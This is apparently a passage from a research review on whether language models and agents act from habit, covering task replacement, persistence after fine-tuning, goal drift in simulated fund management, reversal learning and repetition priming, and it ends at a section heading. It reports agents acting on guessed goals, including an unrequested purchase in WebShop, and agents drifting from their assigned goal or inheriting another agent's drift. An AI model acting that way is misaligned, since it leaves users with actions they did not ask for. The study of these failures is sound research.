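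The prompt called for some analysis, then either one action or one question for the user. Five models answered ten times at each moment. GPT-5.6-Sol gave an action in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, and a question about the task in the rest. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gave an action in more than 91% of responses in all three.

Liu and colleagues then compared moments when the context suggested a next step with moments when it left a choice open. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has an obvious next step, opening the safe, while an agent that has just picked up the phone could take it anywhere. In WebShop, the first kind of page had every option selected, such as colour and size, and the second had at least one still to choose. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the agent acted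 without asking, calculated from their reported counts.

| Model | ALFWorld, step suggested | ALFWorld, choice open | ScienceWorld, step suggested | ScienceWorld, choice open | WebShop, step suggested | WebShop, choice open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7 | 28.9 | 60.2 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7 | 14.3 | 58.4 | 13.9 | 99.8 | 92.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3 | 58.3 | 95.8 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 87.2 |
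| Qwen3-32B | 96.3 | 76.9 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 87.8 |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the context strongly affected whether GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted. It had much less effect on Qwen3-8B, which nearly always acted. In WebShop, all five models usually acted even when an option was still open.

Some models acted after writing that they didn't know the task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely mentioned the missing task before acting, but its analysis had a median length of only 106 characters, compared with 3,056 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The difference may therefore reflect how much the models write more than what they take into account.

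### Could carrying on be a sensible guess?

An agent that continues without a stated task may be inferring the task from the context. The recorded actions came from runs where the agent could see its goal, so they are evidence of what that goal was. If the agent had carried a phone to a safe, the goal was probably to put the phone inside, and opening the door does no harm if it wasn't.

This explanation fits the contrast in the table as well as habit does. An agent that guesses sensibly would act when the context suggests one next step and ask when it doesn't, which is roughly what GPT-5.6-Sol did in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Some actions also make sense for many goals. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether each action depended on the missing details. Of the ALFWorld actions that Qwen3-8B took after acknowledging that it lacked a task, only 48.3% depended on them. The others would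 have served several plausible goals or gathered information.

The explanation is less convincing in WebShop. GPT-5.4 judged that all 920 of those DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash actions depended on details the model didn't have. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that no goal had been stated, but assumed from the previous click on grey curtains that grey was a requirement ("otherwise why click it?"). It then bought the curtains. The guess was reasonable, but an earlier click can be a mistake, and asking the user is much less trouble than an unwanted purchase. The WebShop prompt may have encouraged the model to act, though, because it set a step limit and gave advice about when to stop browsing.

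Liu and colleagues also tested how well guessing works over whole episodes, by giving agents incomplete or contradictory tasks instead of "xxxx". In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf". GPT-5.6-Sol never asked for clarification and succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, compared with 94.7% with the full task. In ScienceWorld, the missing detail could be a rule for deciding which box to put something in. Its success fell from 84.0% to 52.0%, although it could have got the full task by asking a relevant question. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 episodes that it completed with the full task but failed with the incomplete one.

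So guessing made sense in ALFWorld, where the shortened text usually kept the important words, but it hurt performance in ScienceWorld. Acting without a task is weak evidence of habit unless the action depends on something the agent could not reasonably infer.

### Replacing the task

Replacing the task avoids most of this difficulty, because the agent can read what it should do. Liu and colleagues built 458 pairs in which the history and the current observation fit an old task, but the prompt states a new one. Suppose the recorded action on a product page was to select blue, and the new task asks for red. An agent that selects blue anyway has repeated an action that no longer fits. They call the frequency of this error source-action persistence:

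source-action persistence = responses that repeat the old action / all responses.

If an agent gives five responses and selects blue in two of them, its persistence is 40%. The measure counts only one particular wrong action, so it gives more direct evidence of a habitual response than other kinds of failure would. Liu and colleagues also replayed each situation to check that the old action conflicted with the new task and that the new task was still possible.

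They then measured persistence while training seven models to imitate recorded actions, a process called supervised fine-tuning. They trained each model separately in each environment for 800 steps. The training data did not include the new tasks. The table shows persistence before and after training, in percent.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4 → 21.1 | 0.5 → 10.2 | 10.0 → 8.6 |
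| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 → 14.3 | 0.6 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1 → 15.3 | 0.5 → 7.8 | 6.2 → 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 → 18.9 | 1.0 → 9.1 | 6.3 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 → 42.9 | 0.0 → 16.3 | 0.1 → 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 → 37.9 | 0.2 → 13.3 | 2.3 → 17.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0 → 55.0 | 2.2 → 33.1 | 4.9 → 22.9 |

Persistence rose with practice in 20 of the 21 cases, an effect that has been hard to find in experiments on people. Part of the rise could come from models learning the response format, because responses in the wrong format count as not repeating the old action. But persistence also rose in 20 of 21 cases when measured from step 20, by which time the models had had some practice with the format.

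A more serious limitation is that persistence measures only one half of a paired test. Like over-activation in the car wash experiments, it measures how often a model gives an answer after the fact that justified it is removed. Training could raise persistence and still make a model's choices depend more on the task, if it also made the model much more likely to choose blue when the task asks for blue. Subtracting persistence from the rate of the same action under the old task, as selectivity does, would show whether this had happened.

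Most responses didn't repeat the old action. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, its persistence in WebShop rose from 7.4% to 11.4%, but 77.8% of its responses there matched a correct next action for the new task. In ALFWorld, only 13.3% matched, though the researchers counted just one next action as correct and others may also be acceptable.

Training an agent to state its task before it acts is a possible remedy, but it did not stop persistence from rising between step 20 and step 800 in any of Liu and colleagues' three environments. They trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that always began with this statement. In one case, the agent was holding a phone beside a drawer, and its new task was to put two phones in a safe. It restated the new task correctly, then repeated the old action of putting the phone in the drawer. The correct restatement rules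 out the simplest kind of misreading. The agent might still have completed the task, because it could take the phone out again, but the test scores only the next action.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training has this effect because a model can predict a recorded action from either the task or the preceding steps, and training rewards both equally. If an agent in the recordings nearly always buys a product after selecting its options, the model can predict the purchase without checking whether the product is the right one. They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the model's processing of another part. Over training, the average weight on the task description fell and the weight on the current observation rose. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because later parts of the input can also carry information about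 the task.

### Training an agent to depend on its task

If imitation allows a model to ignore the task, training could penalise it for doing so. Liu and colleagues call their method Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. It takes a recorded response and calculates how hard that response is to predict under its own task and under a similar but different one. The difficulty, or cost, is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens. The method then compares the two costs:

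ρ = cost under the other task / cost under the original task

penalty = max(0, log ρ at the start of training − log ρ now)

A high ρ means that the response fits its own task much better than the other. Suppose the prediction loss starts at 1.8 under the other task and 1.2 under its own, so ρ = 1.5. Later the model predicts the response easily under both tasks, with losses of 0.22 and 0.20, and ρ falls to 1.1. The penalty is log 1.5 − log 1.1, or about 0.31. Liu and colleagues multiply it by 0.3 and add it to the ordinary training loss. If ρ stays at or above its starting value, there is no penalty.

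On types of task absent from training, the method raised average success across the three environments from 42.5% with ordinary training to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. In ScienceWorld, it worked better when the other task was similar to the original. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 25.4% of episodes after ordinary training, 32.3% when TPNLL used similar tasks, and 24.7% when it used random ones. A random task may be so different that the response is already hard to predict from it, leaving the model little to learn.

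Liu and colleagues adapted the idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to success. This is closer to how a rat learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the persistence of Qwen3-4B from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop. With the added contrast between tasks, persistence still rose, but less, to 8.6% and 28.4%. The increase under ordinary reinforcement learning suggests that imitation isn't the only kind of training that causes the problem, though they tested this on only one small model.

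### Changing the goal partway through

Outside experiments, a goal usually changes because the user has changed their mind. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations where the user revises or withdraws earlier requests. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as outdated information in the conversations increased. Eight models also fully solved fewer tasks when they had to work out the final request from a changing conversation than when they received it in one message. On another set of tasks, a system that wrote down the current requirements before answering raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467.

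These results don't show that the models were following a habit, because a long conversation with many corrections is also harder to understand. Two studies of web agents have a similar limitation. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted six models with added, revised or withdrawn requests and found that they often continued to act on outdated assumptions. *DynaRev* (2026) changed the request when an agent reached a set stage of its task, so that agents taking different routes received the change at comparable points. The agents often met only some of the requirements.

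Stock trading provides a more controlled test, because an agent can't serve both goals at once. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents act as fund managers whose assigned goal was to cut the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to low-emission stocks. The researchers use "goal drift" to mean a departure from the assigned goal, and score it from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

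Longer periods of pursuing profit led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally better at buying the right new stocks than at selling the old ones. Without pressure to chase profit, for instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost no drift in its purchases but still failed to sell the old stocks. The agent had stopped buying those stocks but hadn't undone what it did earlier, so this kind of drift isn't really the persistence of an old action.

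The goal being further back in the text explains little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift was mostly much lower. They also tried keeping the user's messages but replacing the agent's own messages with random strings. Agents tended to continue the meaningless pattern, and the models that did so most were generally those that had drifted most in the original experiment. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

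Newer models are harder to distract, but some still drift when they take over from an agent that has already drifted. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reused the trading simulation and sent agents messages urging them to abandon their assigned goal of profit. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept almost entirely to that goal for 30 rounds. The researchers then had the models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although they had resisted the same pressure when starting afresh. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

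Menon and colleagues also ran a test much like task replacement. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they changed the goal in its instructions to low emissions and left its earlier actions in view. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning mode on usually switched. Nobody told the agents that the goal had changed, so some may have missed the edit. Asking them to state their current goal would help distinguish a missed edit from persistence.

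### Staying after wins and after losses

An agent can also learn from results that an action has stopped working, without anyone changing its instructions. In a reversal-learning task, one of two options pays off more often until the odds change. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, had models choose between two planets 250 times, winning or losing 100 coins each time. The planets' probabilities of paying off were 0.8 and 0.2, then 0.5 each, then 0.2 and 0.8, and then the cycle repeated. The odds changed once a model had mostly chosen the target planet over its last ten choices, or after 16 rounds if it hadn't. The models were told in the prompt that the odds might change several times, and they had to answer with a single letter.

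All three models repeated a choice more than 93% of the time after a win. The table shows how often they switched after a loss, how many rounds on average they kept choosing the previously better planet after a reversal (perseveration), and how often they won. The last row gives the human results that Wang and colleagues used for comparison.

| | Switches after a loss | Perseveration in rounds | Wins out of 250 |
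|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

Picking a planet at random would win about 125 times, because the two probabilities always add up to one. DeepSeek-V3.2 won far less often than chance, and the other two models won about as often as chance. When the odds changed in a random order, GPT-5.2 won 131 times and Gemini-3-Flash 136 times, close to the human figure.

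Switching rarely after a loss isn't always a mistake. Suppose a player is 90% sure that the current planet is the one that pays off 80% of the time, and the only alternative is that it pays off 20% of the time. After one loss, the probability that it is the better planet is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69,

so staying is still the better choice. A second loss lowers it to about 0.36, and the player should switch. People may therefore switch too readily, and seven rounds of perseveration is better evidence of rigidity than a low rate of switching after single losses.

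The average perseveration figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 19.6 rounds, but the odds never stayed the same for more than 16, so the count must have continued after the odds changed again. In the random version, the same planet can also be the better one before and after a period of even odds. Under the published definition, staying with that planet then counts as perseveration, even though it is the right choice. This could partly explain why all three models appeared to perseverate more in the random version while losing less from it.

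Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model in which each result raises or lowers the estimated value of a choice. For DeepSeek-V3.2, losses barely changed that value. Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally from wins and losses, but even a small difference in value made it almost certain to pick the higher-valued option. Two models can therefore appear similarly slow to switch choices for different reasons. The researchers warn against taking these estimates literally, because the learning model doesn't represent the possibility that the odds have suddenly changed.

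### Keeping a goal that is no longer worth pursuing

People often persist with a goal after a better one has become available. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using a fishing game that earlier researchers had given to people. The player fills a net with crab, octopus or fish, and scores a point when it is full. Each round offers a different amount of each animal. Changing to another animal empties the net.

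Suppose the net holds 33 units and contains 10 of crab, and each round now offers 2 units of crab or 8 of octopus. If the offers stay the same, filling the net with crab takes 12 more rounds, while starting again with octopus takes only 5, so the player should switch. Molinaro and colleagues calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0, and a positive score means too much persistence.

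People scored 3.17 on average, compared with 2.67 for Qwen3 32B, 2.49 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.55 for GPT-5. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, scored −1.68 because it switched too often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched so rarely that it had no finite score. It abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each.

Models and people can have similar persistence scores but behave differently. Qwen3 32B was about as persistent as people but filled fewer nets (34 compared with 39), partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on both measures, though its training data may have included the published human results.

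The same study included a potion-making game in which players chose which potion to attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although it got the recipe right only 7% of the time. GPT-5 repeated its choice just as often but got the recipe right 87% of the time, so it had found something that worked and kept doing it. The repetition rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two models. When Molinaro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the game with the same structure but about acrobatic moves, its accuracy rose to 45%, but it still repeated its goal 96% of the time.

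### When a model represents the better action but chooses another

An agent that keeps making a bad choice may have misjudged its options, or judged them correctly but failed to act on that judgement. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, to distinguish these cases. The agents either crossed a small grid with hidden obstacles or shopped in WebShop. They often got stuck in loops, and Qwen2.5-7B repeated a pair of actions at least once in 81% of its grid runs.

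The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula, to predict which action is better from the numbers inside the model. In the grid, the probe identified the better move while the agent chose a worse one at 34% to 58% of decision points. The reverse happened at no more than 2%. In WebShop, the probe was right and the agent wrong at 40% to 44% of decision points, and the reverse happened at 8% to 13%.

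A successful probe doesn't prove that the model had worked out which action was better. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it might have learned to combine information that the model itself never combined. In the grid, the probe did well even where simply heading towards the goal would fail, such as when the agent had to go round an obstacle. But when Luo and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers in the direction the probe used, the agent's choices changed little and inconsistently, so the model may not have been using the information in that form.

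Luo and colleagues had more effect when they measured how the model's internal numbers usually differ between better and worse actions, then shifted the numbers along those differences. Success in the grid rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. The average WebShop score of Qwen2.5-32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The grid results may overstate the method's effect, since the researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the valid move that the probe rated highest. The WebShop improvement doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that the model makes some bad choices because it fails to use information it already has.

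## What does repetition show?

Researchers use repetition in three ways to study different things. They may show a model the same word several times in one context to see how earlier encounters affect later ones. They may send the same prompt a hundred times in separate conversations to measure how consistent the answers are. Or they may let answers accumulate within a conversation to see whether the model starts to repeat them.

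### Repetition priming in people

People usually recognise a word faster if they have met it recently. This is repetition priming, the effect behind Jacoby's word-fragment experiments, and it weakens as other items come in between. Merema and Speelman (2015), in *The Interdependence of Long- and Short-Term Components in Unmasked Repetition Priming*, quote a formula that Elinor McKone fitted to such data in 1995:

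P = 93.5 × e^(−0.63L) + 49.1

P is the time saved in milliseconds, and L is the number of items between the two presentations. An immediate repetition saves about 143 milliseconds, and a repetition after three other items saves about 63. In Merema and Speelman's own experiment, people were 27% faster on an immediate repetition and still 10% faster after about 330 items.

The saving can come from two sources. Someone who has judged a lion to be living may identify the lion more easily the next time, or may just retrieve the answer "living". According to *Stimulus–response bindings in priming* (Henson, Eckstein and colleagues, 2014), a single pairing of an object with a response can be enough for this retrieval. To separate the two sources, researchers can change the question so that the old answer becomes wrong. *No effect of hippocampal lesions on stimulus-response bindings* describes a procedure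 in which people first judge whether an object is bigger than a shoebox, and later compare it with something else. If they were retrieving the old answer, most of the saving should disappear.

### Repeating words to 15 models

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, ran similar experiments on seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones. In one task, the models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances (the lag), and the earlier questions and answers stayed in the context. The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured the correct answer:

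margin = log P(correct) − log P(incorrect)

priming = margin at a later presentation − margin at the first presentation

If the margin rises from 1 to 3, priming is +2 and the odds of the correct answer have grown by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A negative value means that repetition made the correct answer less likely.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___". The 21 targets were words (here, "rash") that only 5% to 15% of people had given for those sentences. Each target fitted four different sentences, with lags of 1, 3 or 7. Since there was no single wrong answer, priming was the change in the log-probability of the target word. The table shows priming between the first and fourth presentations, averaged over lags.

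| Model | Living or nonliving, base | Living or nonliving, instruction-tuned | Sentences, base | Sentences, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +6.89 | +2.05 | +4.12 | +1.02 |
| Mistral 7B | +5.34 | −1.63 | +3.24 | +1.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +5.04 | +3.21 | +3.71 | +1.85 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +5.18 | +3.78 | +2.11 | +1.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +5.59 | +3.31 | +2.42 | +1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.52 | +2.31 | +2.78 | +1.14 |
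| Qwen2.5 14B | +5.32 | −4.14 | +2.95 | +0.61 |
| Phi-4 14B | not tested | +3.80 | not tested | +1.62 |

Base models gained from repetition whatever the lag. Instruction-tuned models gained less, and their gains mostly shrank as the lag grew. After correction for multiple comparisons, this decline was significant for five of the eight instruction-tuned models in the first task and six of the eight in the second, the sentence task. Repetition made two instruction-tuned models worse in the first task, lowering the largest Qwen model's odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 63. It made no model worse in the sentence task.

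Ren and Wang also had 40 people classify ten of the nouns, and their average response time fell from 648 to 539 milliseconds over the four presentations. In the sentence task, another 38 people gave the target word 11.2% of the time without having seen it, 28.4% after seeing it once and 41.7% after three times. Their gains shrank as the lag increased, as in most instruction-tuned models, but repetition never made people's performance worse.

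### Is this automatic and controlled processing?

Ren and Wang conclude that base models process repeated words automatically, in Shiffrin and Schneider's sense, while instruction-tuned models process them in a controlled way. They base this partly on the fading of priming, but priming also fades in people, and psychologists don't usually take that as a sign of control. *Memory for affixes in a long-lag priming paradigm* predicts nearly the opposite, that leftover activation will fade and that distance will make no difference when people recollect a specific earlier encounter.

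The design may also explain why base models seemed unaffected by lag. The researchers cleared the context before each noun's first presentation. By the fourth presentation, the context also contained 3 to 45 other words, most with answers, and the model could have learned the task from these examples. Longer lags meant more examples, which could have hidden any fading of the repetition effect.

Two of the follow-up tests suggest that this matters. In one, Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots. Average priming in base models fell to +0.70, about 15% of its previous level, so most of the original gain depended on having answers in the context. The small remaining gain seemed to fade with lag, as priming does in people. In six of the seven base models, it was 18% to 26% lower at a lag of 15 than at a lag of 1.

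The other follow-up test labelled the two categories A and B, presented 20 words three times each, and then swapped the labels. Llama 3's base model had an average margin of 0.98 when it first saw the words. After the swap, its margin was 4.02 on new words and 5.02 on the original ones, so most of the improvement didn't require repeating a word. A fairer measure of priming would compare a repeated word with a new word at the same point in the list.

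After the swap, three of the seven base models did significantly better on old words than on new ones, and no instruction-tuned model did. Ren and Wang count this advantage as evidence of automatic processing, because something about the word carried over to the new labels. But when Shiffrin and Schneider swapped their letters, practised people did worse than beginners. A model with a habit of answering "A" to "tiger" should also do worse on old words than on new ones. Llama 3 did better on the old words and classified all of them correctly under the new rule, which is how a flexible system would behave. The comparison is loose, though, since the model had seen each word three times and the people had practised for 2,100 trials.

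Removing the answers affected instruction-tuned models differently, making priming negative on average in all eight. Ren and Wang attribute this to controlled processing when an expected answer is missing. In people, however, dependence on context isn't a reliable sign of control. Henson and colleagues report that people are more likely to retrieve an old response while still doing the same task, although the retrieval needs neither attention nor awareness.

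The reversals are also weaker evidence of control than they seem, because repetition can lower a word's probability in base models too. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) gave 13 models up to 30 copies of a noun in a row, followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is". In 12 of the models, the noun's average probability rose and then fell as the number of copies increased. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it peaked at 0.134 with five copies and was 0.106 with 30. Directly after the copies, with no new sentence, the noun's probability rose and then levelled off in all three models tested.

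Wang bases the main claim, that the effect appears in all 13 models, on how far each word's probability falls from its peak. This drop can't be negative, and random variation alone would make it positive, so the average curves are better evidence. Thirty copies in a row are also very different from four presentations with other words in between. But the result shows that a reversal doesn't have to come from instruction tuning.

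Ren and Wang concede that the results could also arise because later training teaches models to avoid repetition. *ParaPO* (2025) provides some indirect support, since it found that instruction tuning greatly reduced how often models copied their training text, although that is not the same as repeating a word from the prompt. A general tendency to avoid repeated words should have had its largest effect in the sentence task, where the correct answer was the repeated word, yet all eight instruction-tuned models gained there. The tendency might explain why they gained less than base models, but it doesn't easily explain the two reversals in the other task.

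A model trained on conversations might also have learned that people often repeat a question when the first answer was wrong. This would fit the largest Qwen model, whose average priming over the later presentations rose from −2.84 to −0.61 when dots replaced its earlier answers. It doesn't fit the other seven instruction-tuned models, which did worse without their earlier answers.

The most direct evidence about mechanism comes from switching off attention heads, the components that let a model use information from earlier in the text. In two pairs of models, Ren and Wang switched off the ten heads whose attention to a word's earlier occurrences best predicted priming. Priming in Llama 3's base model fell from 6.89 to 2.62, but only to 6.12 when they switched off ten random heads. Priming in this model evidently depends on the selected heads. In the instruction-tuned version, priming barely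 changed, from 2.05 to 1.97. That result is harder to interpret because attention hardly predicted priming in instruction-tuned models, so the ranking may have missed the heads that mattered.

Instruction tuning seems to change how repetition affects a model, but these experiments don't establish that tuning replaces automatic processing with controlled processing. Identical behaviour can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that models can produce the same repetitive text through partly separate internal mechanisms, depending on whether the repetition arose on its own or continued a pattern in the prompt.

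### The same answer a hundred times

Sampling a prompt many times shows how likely a model is to give a particular answer, but not what the answer depends on. If the model gives the answer with probability p, the chance that 100 separate runs all give it is p¹⁰⁰. For p = 0.97 this is about 5%, so 100 identical answers suggest that p is above roughly 0.97.

Suppose one model recites "5 cents" whenever it sees the bat-and-ball problem, and another works out the price correctly each time. Both will answer "5 cents" 100 times out of 100. Bayes' rule shows how much this should affect a researcher's opinion:

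P(habit | 100 same) / P(argument | 100 same) = [P(100 same | habit) / P(100 same | argument)] × [P(habit) / P(argument)]

If a strong habit and a sound argument would both produce 100 identical answers almost every time, the likelihood ratio is about 1, so seeing 100 identical answers barely changes the odds that the answer comes from habit. Mixed answers are no more informative about the cause, since a weak habit and a finely balanced argument can both produce them.

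Consistency also depends on the sampling software. Its temperature setting, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. At T = 1 these probabilities don't change, but at T = 0.1 the first answer's share rises to

0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98,

so a slight preference can look like near-certainty.

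Consistency also does not show that an answer is right. *Pigeonholing* had models answer each difficult science question 50 times and measured the spread of their answers as entropy, which is 0 bits if all the answers are the same and 2 bits if the four options are equally common. For Gemma 2 9B, the average entropy was 0.86 bits. It fell to 0 when the conversation already contained ten copies of a wrong answer, and to 0.01 when it contained ten copies of the right answer.

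Repeated sampling is more useful with paired prompts, such as the car wash question and its gift card version. Running each prompt many times gives a precise estimate for each, and comparing the estimates shows whether the answer depends on the constraint.

### When earlier answers accumulate

*Pigeonholing* also tested how much an answer already in the conversation affects accuracy. The researchers inserted a wrong answer, either as the assistant's own in earlier turns or as a suggestion from the user. The table shows the percentage correct on 43 questions about geometric shapes.

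| Model | No earlier answer | Assistant wrong in two earlier turns | User suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

More repetitions usually did more harm. Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B fell from 65.1% to 58.8% after one turn with a wrong answer and to 49.3% after five such turns. Models also copied the specific wrong answer they had seen. When Gemma 2 9B got a science question wrong, its answer matched the planted one 70% of the time after two wrong turns and 99% after ten. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance.

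Open-ended answers also became less varied, though more so in some models than in others. In 50 attempts at questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49.4 differently worded replies. That average dropped to 7.9 after five turns with the same reply, and to 28.1 after a single suggestion from the user. GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48.5 to 45.6 after five turns. Gemini had hardly ever copied the planted solution in the programming problems described earlier, so a model's resistance on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its resistance on another.

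A model could copy an earlier answer because it picked up a pattern within the conversation, or because of a reasonable guess that the answer is acceptable, since the user hasn't objected to it. That guess makes more sense for open-ended questions than for geometry, where five copies of an answer are no better evidence than one. To test for a habit more directly, researchers could plant an answer that was correct for the earlier question and then change a number in the final question. A model that still gave the old answer would be behaving much like the agents that repeated an old action after their task had changed.

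The researchers trained three small models on questions with wrong answers planted in the context. This made the models considerably more accurate on new questions with planted errors than ordinary training did. They might have learned either to work out the answer or to reject whatever the context suggests. Planting correct answers in the same tests would distinguish these possibilities. The training did not reliably help models recover from their own mistakes.

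### Giving a model the whole prompt twice

Repeating an entire prompt can improve answers, probably because of the order in which models process text. In most language models, the internal representation of each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a multiple-choice question lists the options before the passage they refer to, the model processes the options without any information from the passage.

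Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models on reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which was hardly better than with no passage. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy to 62.8%, even though the models could already recite them without the repetition.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt. In February and March 2025, they tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without letting them write out their reasoning. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce about seven significant differences, split between gains and losses. The largest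 gains came on artificial tasks, such as naming the 25th person in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content and not the extra length.

The gains on ordinary questions can be small. In Widjaja, Kim and colleagues' *PARTREP* (2026), repeating the prompt raised the average score of Qwen2.5-3B on seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5% to 60.3%. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict gave nearly the same average, 68.3%, without the drop on MMLU.

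The second copy contains no new facts, and the models wrote no reasoning before they answered, so the improvement must come from computation the model does while it processes the prompt. *Reading Between the Dots* gives more direct evidence of such computation. It studied two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they solved multi-step problems with only meaningless filler, such as dots, before the answer. The intermediate results could be recovered from the models' internal states with 80% to 95% accuracy. An answer without written reasoning can therefore still depend on several steps of work.

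Leviathan and colleagues found that repeating the prompt helped much less when they asked models to think step by step. Across 28 comparisons, repetition led to five significant gains, one loss and 22 results with no clear difference. They suggest this is because written reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy.

If a model's wrong answer becomes right when the prompt appears twice, the order of the text, rather than a habit, may have caused the error. The improvement doesn't prove that the model deliberated, since finding the 25th name in a list mostly requires keeping count. Researchers could test whether repetition helps a model use the constraint in the car wash question by giving the washing and gift card versions with the text appearing once and then twice, and checking whether selectivity rises.

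## What changes when a model has less or more room to reason?

Psychologists use deadlines and second tasks to restrict people's deliberation. By analogy, if a language model's correct answer depends on deliberation, restricting that deliberation should push the model towards the answer that the cue suggests. A drop in accuracy alone wouldn't show that the correct answer depended on deliberation, because almost any disturbance can make a model less accurate.

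Suppose a model solves 90 out of 100 problems like the bat and ball. On the other ten, it gives the tempting wrong answer, or lure, five times and some other wrong answer five times. With less room to reason, it solves only 60. If 33 of the 40 errors are now lures, the cue has gained influence, but if only 13 are, the model has mostly become more error-prone in general. Researchers therefore need to count lures separately from other errors. It also helps to include problems whose tempting answer is correct. Accuracy on these should fall little, as in De Neys's experiment with dot patterns.

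Researchers limit a model's room to reason by forbidding written reasoning, adding a second task or making the problem harder to follow. They use these methods because a deadline has no exact equivalent in a model, which does the same amount of computation for each token however urgent the request sounds.

### Reflection problems with and without written reasoning

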